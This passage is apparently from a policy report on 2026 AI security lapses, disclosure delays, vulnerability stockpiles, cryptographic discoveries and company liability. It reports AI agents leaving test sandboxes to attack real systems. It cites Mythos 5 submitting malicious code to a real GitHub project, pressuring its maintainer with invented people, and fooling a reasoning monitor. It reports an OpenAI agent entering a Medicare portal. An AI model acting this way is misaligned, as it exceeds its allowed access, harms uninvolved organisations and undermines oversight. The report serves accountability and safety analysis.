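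Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, saying the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated reasoning. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was also partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. An open connection let the models reach real systems, but a better-behaved model would have done much less with that access.

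### Government testers and government targets

AISI, an experienced public tester, had similar trouble. In August it disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Unlike Anthropic's evaluator, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose.

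In one of these tests, in July, Mythos 5 failed to reach its simulated target and turned to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises the analyses that AISI and Anthropic published in October. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that the model often went ahead even after testers told it that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

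Other agents reached government systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia had opened a forensic investigation. An operator that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what has changed on its servers, so Australia bore most of the consequences of the delay.

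KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. An OpenAI spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the problem, which would include Google. But OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

### How long detection and disclosure took

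The table counts from the start of each lapse. "At most" marks cases where only the latest possible date is known.

| Event | Who was exposed | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors use Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anyone the users might have attacked | An outsider, who told Anthropic | About two weeks | Two weeks (Bloomberg); four months (Anthropic's full account) |
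| Biological filters off for contractors, from May 2025 | The general public | Anthropic | About 11 months | About 15 months |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, its customers, users of other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | At most 5 days (Hugging Face); 8 days (OpenAI) | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Claude models enter three organisations, from April 2026 | The three organisations and the owners of 15 systems | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | Up to about three months | Victims 3 days after discovery; the public 6 days after |
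| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target, January 2026 | Outside organisations | Anthropic | About seven months | About eight months |
| Mythos 5 targets a GitHub project in an AISI test, July 2026 | The maintainer and the project's users | AISI | At most five weeks | At most five weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | The Australian government and the portal's users | Not the Australian government | At most 84 days | 84 days to the government; at most 104 to the public |
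| OpenAI agent escapes during training, 20 September 2026 | The operator of an outside chatbot | OpenAI | Minutes | About a week |

Hugging Face, a technology company with security staff, is the only victim in these incidents known to have caught the intruder itself. A small business would be less likely to do so, and two of the organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing. Outsiders therefore depend on the AI company to find its own mistakes, and Anthropic took months to find four of them although it had the transcripts the whole time.

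Once Anthropic started looking, it took a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so it could have found them much earlier by routinely checking every run. For most transcripts, it had automatically reviewed only a sample, and only after the fact.

### Shared evaluators and vendors

The same outside firm built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. In July Anthropic identified it as Irregular, which also tested GLM-5.3. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also referred to a separate incident involving Irregular.

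Few people can build a realistic cyber test, so it makes sense for companies to share evaluators. But a mistake in one evaluator's set-up can then affect several companies' models, which run there without their usual safeguards. The company and the evaluator may also each assume that the other has checked that the test is isolated. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner.

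METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has become another organisation that rival companies depend on. OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic asked it to investigate four incidents of its own, so METR sees confidential material from both. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

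The contractor cases follow the same pattern. Hackers who broke into Mercor learned information that helped other people find an Anthropic model. A company can bring its own network up to a high RAND security level and still lose control of access to its models through a supplier at a much lower level.

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the rules listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each test. Evaluators should also make sure the task has a solution, since agents that can't complete a task tend to look outside the test environment. Prompts should state the limits as instructions, and a monitor should end any run that breaks them. Most of these rules take little effort to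 follow, and any one of several might have prevented the incidents. But they are commitments to Anthropic alone, so an evaluator can test another company's model under looser rules unless that company asks for the same.

### What Congress could not learn

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, sent Anthropic questions about its incidents. The company replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had withheld the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions.

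His most important question was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. He got no answer to that, or to his question about which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He also asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the risk, whether anyone had seen odd network traffic before 23 July, and when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, the victims or the government. An airline would expect to answer similar basic questions after a near-collision.

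Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week after his second letter, the company disclosed a fourth. It had found the missed transcripts in August, so it may already have had reason to doubt the count of three when it replied to him.

The September report answered some of his questions. It described how Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number, first with payment credentials and then by looking for cryptocurrency. Anthropic also published the transcript of that incident and the results of its follow-up experiments. The statement that a wider search found nothing of similar severity is useful, but it doesn't show how often models left their containers.

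Anthropic had some good reasons to hold material back. It said that publishing more transcripts could expose the organisations its models had attacked, and a detailed log of a successful attack can help the next attacker. But neither reason explains why a company would withhold a count or its rules for reporting incidents.

Casar's letter had no legal force because it came from a single member of Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted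 messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents. According to the complaint, it told investigators that there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the numbers are right, though, the public knew of about a third of the cases at most. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

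### The companies' replies

The known damage from both companies' incidents was small. Hugging Face reported no effect on customers beyond the five datasets, the malicious Python code ran on 15 systems, and the GitHub attack failed. Nobody has shown that a contractor used Mythos Preview or the unfiltered models to hurt anyone.

This is evidence against the more alarming accounts of these events, but it is weak evidence of how bad the next one could be. In Anthropic's cases, the models used mostly basic methods against weak defences. The models were all trying to complete exercises, and they gained nothing by causing more damage than the exercise seemed to need. A person who wanted to do harm would have used the same access differently. Since most victims didn't notice the intrusions, the known damage is largely what the AI companies found and chose to report.

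The companies also disclosed a good deal voluntarily, which is the strongest point in their favour. Otherwise, nobody outside might have learned of Anthropic's four incidents or the missing biological filters. thezvi said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August Risk Report, and was surprised only that Anthropic admitted to them all, provided it was not silently omitting the worst.

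Outsiders can't check that condition, but they can look at the corrections. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk, raised its count of incidents from three to four, added the deleted records, and replaced an operational explanation with one that also blamed the models' behaviour. All four changes made the events look more serious. If the first accounts were only hurried, some corrections should have made the events look less serious. Four corrections is a small sample, but it seems wise to treat any company's first account of an incident as a lower limit on how serious it was.

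OpenAI points out that it commissioned an independent report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods. In October it gave METR researchers the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes one security professional who called this the best news of the week. It also quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who objected that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, whereas large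 banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with that access would still find more than a congressman could from outside the company.

After pausing some tests and training, both companies also changed their practices. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can carry it out. In Anthropic's trials, this kind of live monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A second monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. In a replica of that scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The company cautions that these rates may not carry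 over to the real world, because the replica was itself a simulation.

OpenAI has restricted internet access and added isolation and monitoring. The first known test of these changes came on 20 September, when an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, down from weeks in the summer. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. By comparison, Mythos 5's malicious code took about an hour to reach 15 systems.

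## Leaks of what a model has discovered

When a model finds a flaw in someone else's software, the result is usually a short report, sometimes with a working exploit. Until someone fixes the flaw, anyone who reads the report can exploit it without the model. A company with thousands of these reports has something dangerous to guard besides its models.

Reports of the flaws a model has found are easier to steal than its weights. If each report took up 20 kilobytes, 38,000 of them would come to about 760 megabytes, which a thief could copy in 13 minutes at one megabyte per second. A terabyte of weights would take about eleven days. The thief also wouldn't need specialised chips to use the reports. Software maintainers have copies too, because they need to know about a flaw to repair it, and their security may be much weaker than the company's.

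Unlike weights, a finding loses most of its value once people have installed a patch. The size of the store therefore depends on how fast the company finds flaws and how long each one stays open. A company that finds 1,000 flaws a month, each of which takes three months to fix, will have about 3,000 on hand at any time. If fixes take six months, it will have 6,000. (Queueing theorists call this relation Little's law.)

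### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners in Project Glasswing found many software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. R&D World reports that in the first month Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

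Anthropic gave much larger totals on 6 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

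These figures come from the seller, but they look plausible. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* attributes them to 33 organisations, or about 3,900 flaws each over four months. Cloudflare's 2,000 flaws in the first month fit that rate.

Patches lagged far behind. Punto Informatico gives just over 9,300 patches against those totals, or about 7 per cent.

The fixing rate looks even lower for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's code. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed it since it appeared in May. The table compares the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) with the November figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*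 (2026).

| Count | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' survey and Anthropic's scanning, 6 October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 patches | about 7% |
| Anthropic's ledger, early September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's ledger, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

Between the two ledger counts, Anthropic added nearly 800 findings for every fix it recorded. Poireault (2026) stated the conclusion in his headline, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

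The ledger probably makes the record look worse than it is. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger records in seven months, so the ledger leaves out most of what partners did with their own software. VulnCheck also attributes 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish an entry together with a fix. The ledger probably also overstates the number of flaws found, since by November Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. But even if the fixes were doubled and the findings halved, only about 2 per cent of the flaws would be fixed.

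In November, more than 30,000 of the findings had no entry in the ledger, so the public knew of them only as part of a total. If half of those are false or duplicates, about 15,000 real flaws remain. Most would be of little use to an attacker, but a thief would need only a few useful ones.

VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which is somewhat reassuring. If someone had stolen the store and used it widely, investigators would probably have traced more attacks to it by now. But a careful spy who used two or three flaws against a few targets could have escaped notice.

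### Why the store grows

Researchers who find a flaw in software normally tell its maintainer privately and set a deadline, traditionally 90 days, after which they publish. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The deadline exists because some vendors would otherwise put off the repair indefinitely. The maintainer confirms the flaw, writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases it. Users then still have to install the patch, and attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was.

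AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities far more than checking and fixing them. Models can draft a patch, but a person who knows the software still has to judge it, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some of the reports they receive are wrong or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a very widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. Before sending a large batch of reports to one project, Anthropic agrees with the maintainers on a rate they can handle. This is considerate and probably necessary, but Anthropic keeps storing the reports it has yet to send.

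Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes the shorter deadlines Anthropic announced in November. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day limit.

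Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed people would make repairs at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that neither assumption still holds. It says it now sees more cases in which different finders discover the same bug. If a rival's model can find a flaw next month, keeping quiet about it for three months protects users much less than it used to. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, ExecutiveGov reports.

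A shorter disclosure deadline will reduce the number of unpublished flaws Anthropic holds, but some flaws will be published before they are fixed. If a volunteer needs 60 days to write a patch and Anthropic publishes after 30, every attacker can use the flaw for a month, when previously only someone who had stolen it could. Some maintainers will presumably work faster under the pressure, and Anthropic says it will include a patch or a workaround where it can. Whether the shorter deadline helps depends on how often someone else would have found the flaw in those 30 days anyway, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

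Anthropic also made exceptions to the deadlines. It will negotiate a timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require changing an internet standard. The deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from the free scanning service, and Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to them. It was still holding serious reports more than 90 days old, past its existing limit, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

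### The tools that leaked from the NSA

The best-known leak of this kind came from a government. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's secrets. How the group got them is not publicly known. The NSA has not confirmed that the tools were its own, but Microsoft and former NSA employees have said they were.

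One of the tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The tool let an attacker run code on another machine over the network without a password, so a program using it could copy itself from computer to computer. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

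Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, someone released WannaCry, a program that spread through EternalBlue, encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 infected computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The Department of Health later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion or more. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

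NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Its makers, whom both governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it soon spread well beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million, and a White House estimate put the total at $10 billion. The leak is to blame for only part of this, because NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to reach others on the same network, including patched ones. It would have done serious damage even without EternalBlue.

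None of the English hospitals had any dealings with the NSA. Those that hadn't installed the available patch bear some responsibility, but two months is not long for an organisation with thousands of machines and some medical equipment that it can't easily update. Most of the findings in Anthropic's ledger have no patch, so the victims of a leak there couldn't have installed one.

A stolen list of bug reports produced by an AI would be harder to use than EternalBlue, which the NSA had spent years turning into a reliable weapon, and few flaws of any kind allow a program to spread by itself. But models that write exploits reduce the work of turning a bug report into a weapon, and a thief could use an open-weight model to do this.

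The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to get the NSA's tools. The security firm Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of them since March 2016, probably after capturing them during an attack. So moving a dangerous finding from a company to a government doesn't by itself make it safe. A state also has a reason to keep flaws unpatched so it can use them, and the NSA kept this one unpatched for years.

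### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a newer family of methods depends on problems about elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both kinds of problem. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST therefore published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and organisations have slowly begun to adopt them.

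Two separate AI discoveries about encryption became news within three days, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Unreleased Claude models had found a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the method is dramatically slower than existing attacks at real key sizes. The company still lost some long-term confidence in lattices with extra algebraic structure, which both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

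A panel of 21 outside researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) puts the panel's lower limit for the attack at a 302-digit number of quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the requirement in qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which seems to be a mistake. Either way, nobody will build such a machine. But the panel expects people to improve the attack soon. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel asked NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

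Even this harmless result caused a scare, because rumours spread for days before the papers appeared. Nadim Kobeissi, one of the cryptographers who received a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners before publication. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he then asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me".

The more serious warning came on 2 December, when the NSA said AI companies had worked with the government to disclose discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It called the threat significant. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not identify the companies or the algorithms, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption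 upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's published work, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times).

The NSA's statement and the joint one are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. It might affect almost everyone, but only in a few years, or it might affect a few systems now. The agencies didn't say which they meant.

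Others claimed more than the agencies had. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main examples as of 4 December. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a source he called reliable had told him that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken. He added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They call a method broken if an attack takes less effort than expected, even when the attack is still far too slow to use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list of methods for operators to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves could be attacked with ordinary computers.

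That list is weak evidence by itself. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe any of the algorithms as broken or weakened. The NSA had not approved any of them for the classified and military systems the guidance covers, so it had reason to want them removed anyway. It also suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which it would hardly have done if it thought RSA itself was broken.

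On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) repeats the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public. The companies still did not name an algorithm. The weaknesses are probably in RSA or elliptic curves, as Prince and Valsorda guessed, because the companies' remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards that replace them. Only a small group knows how much the weaknesses reduce the work of an attack.

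Two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could do the same. A thief could also steal the findings from at least two companies, as well as from the government offices that received the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

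A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method takes much longer to fix than a flaw in a program. No single vendor can fix it, because the method is built into browsers, bank systems, payment cards and equipment that may run for decades. A finding like this could therefore stay dangerous for years.

Replacing the encryption method also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Intelligence services copy encrypted traffic they can't read and store it until they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA said on 2 December that adversaries were already doing this.

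The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old method. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret. If a hospital needs four years to change its systems and its records should stay private for 30, the old encryption has to hold for 34 years. An organisation can estimate x and y itself, but a new mathematical weakness lowers z, and for now only the finders and the government have much idea by how much.

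The plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which found the weakness, offer a hint about it. Both say they are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has also brought its target forward to 2027. An order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for everything else. All three companies therefore want to finish about three years before the government's first deadline. The gap isn't proof of alarm, since technology companies can change their systems more easily than a government can, but two of the three know exactly what the weakness is.

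Replacing signature methods is less urgent than replacing encryption, because a forged signature works only while other systems still accept the old method. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them at any time after the encryption is broken, even if everyone has since switched to a new method.

Theft by a state is the worst case for a cryptographic discovery, because a state is also likely to have an archive of other people's traffic to use it on. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility of someone stealing the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries. According to the reported ratings, neither company's security could keep out a leading intelligence service.

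### Who decides what happens to a finding

When an American agency finds a software flaw, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw for its own operations. The White House published the current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, State, Homeland Security and the CIA, weigh how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence. They can disclose the flaw, restrict it, or share it with selected parties. If they keep it secret, they have to review the decision every year.

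| | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Anthropic's software findings | The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of government officials; the NSA provides the secretariat | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, in consultation with the US government |
| Who else has a say | Senior White House officials, if agencies disagree | The maintainer, on timing | Unknown |
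| Time limit on secrecy | None, but a yearly review | 90 days; 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, with exceptions | None published |
| What the public learns | Yearly totals of flaws disclosed | Totals and a ledger | That weaknesses exist |

The process has well-known faults. Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If the agency did know and kept them secret, the world lost years in which it could have replaced the old methods at an orderly pace.

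The board also wasn't built to handle large numbers of flaws. The government's first public count, for 2023, was 39 disclosed flaws. If officials spent ten minutes on each of the 33,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported in October, they would need 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years. *After the Flood* (2026), by Jason Healey and Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues that the flood of flaws from AI requires changes to the process.

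For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's private policy is in some ways better than the government's. It sets deadlines and normally leads to disclosure, and the company has no intelligence officers who want flaws left unfixed. But Anthropic wrote the policy, changed it in November and decides on the exceptions, and nobody representing the software's users has a vote. The government's board at least includes departments responsible for trade, banks and domestic infrastructure.

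The cryptographic weaknesses fall outside both arrangements. The companies reported them to the US government and mention no other government, although the same mathematics protects people everywhere. According to press accounts that Cornelißen summarises, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic before the public warning to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small, closed team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. The agency had a good reason to ask, since every extra researcher who knows of a weakness might leak it. But the agency also gains more than anyone else in the government when a weakness stays secret. There is no sign that officials from Commerce or Treasury would have any say over what such a team publishes.

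## Whether a company's own incentives are enough

AI companies have good reasons to guard a dangerous model. A theft could hand their work to a rival, and a public scandal could drive customers away. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) disagrees with the AI companies, lobbyists and politicians who argue that onerous regulation is unnecessary because firms already want to avoid a catastrophe. Companies' own incentives may be too weak to make them spend as much on security as outsiders need.

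### The cost a company leaves out

Let x be the amount a company spends on security in a year, and p(x) the chance of a theft that year, which falls as x rises. Let A be the company's own loss from a theft and B the loss to everyone else. A company that considers only its own costs chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x)A

while the best choice for society as a whole minimises

x + p(x)(A + B).

The company stops spending on security when another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar. If a security failure would also cause large losses for other people, that dollar might still have reduced their expected losses by twenty dollars.

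Suppose, for illustration only, that a security measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The measure saves the company 3 per cent of $10 billion, or $0.3 billion a year, so the company declines it. But it saves society 3 per cent of $210 billion, or $6.3 billion a year, which is over six times the measure's price.

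This result depends heavily on the $10 billion figure. The company would buy the measure without outside pressure if a theft would cost it more than about $33 billion. That is less than 2 per cent of the value of a $2 trillion company, and a theft that put a rival ahead could easily cost that much. But a thief who quietly used the model to attack hospitals would take none of the company's customers. The company might never learn of the theft, and its own loss could be close to zero however much the hospitals lost.

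### Making the company pay

Making the company pay for the harm to others has a limited effect, because a company can't pay more than it has. The measure would save the company as much as it saves society only if the company had to pay the full $210 billion and could do so. If it can lose at most $50 billion, including its own direct loss, the measure saves it 3 per cent of that, or $1.5 billion a year.

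| Most the company can lose in a theft | Yearly saving from the measure | Buys it at $1 billion? | Buys it at $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (no liability) | $0.3 billion | No | No |
| $50 billion (liability, limited assets) | $1.5 billion | Yes | No |
| $210 billion (full liability) | $6.3 billion | Yes | Yes |

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full judgment "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how limited assets distort decisions about whether to do something dangerous and how carefully to do it. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Shavell also describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant even though an accident could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on safety.

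The company's incentive also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from liability completely. In the version of the example where the measure costs $2 billion, a company under strict liability would expect to pay $3 billion a year with the measure ($2 billion plus 2 per cent of $50 billion) and $2.5 billion without it, so it would refuse the measure. Under negligence, if courts regard the measure as proper care, the expected cost with it falls to $2.2 billion ($2 billion plus 2 per cent of the company's own $10 billion loss), so the company would buy it.

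*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, shows that the ranking can reverse when care costs money, as security does. Money already spent on security can't go to victims, so security is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. In this example the effect is worth only about $40 million a year, too little to change the decision.

A bigger problem with negligence is that a court has to decide what counts as proper care, and even RAND's experts disagreed about that when the attacker is a state. Negligence law also lets a careful company impose whatever risk remains on others. If even excellent security leaves a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $200 billion loss to others, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, which the company can ignore when it decides whether to build the model.

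### What a $2 trillion company can pay

It is unclear how far this problem applies to companies as rich as the leading AI developers. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and soon fell to around $99. At a $2 trillion valuation, that is a fall of more than $200 billion, about as much as the whole loss in the example, and the company carried on as usual.

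Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and expected about $79 billion more from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It could have paid for the damage from NotPetya, an estimated $10 billion, many times over.

Anthropic's ability to pay is smaller than these figures suggest. It has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, and its market value rests on future profits that investors would doubt after a disaster. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would like the company to borrow at some point. If it went bankrupt, lenders who had taken its assets as security would normally be paid before the victims.

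So for a company like Anthropic, limited assets matter mainly in a catastrophe much worse than any past cyberattack. Less damage would exhaust the assets of a smaller laboratory, and less still those of the contractors and evaluators that were the weak point in several of the year's lapses. A data-labelling firm could expose a frontier model and go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Shavell's remedy is to also hold liable a richer party that can control the risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI were liable for their suppliers' lapses, they would have a strong reason to choose and check those suppliers carefully.

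### Proving a claim

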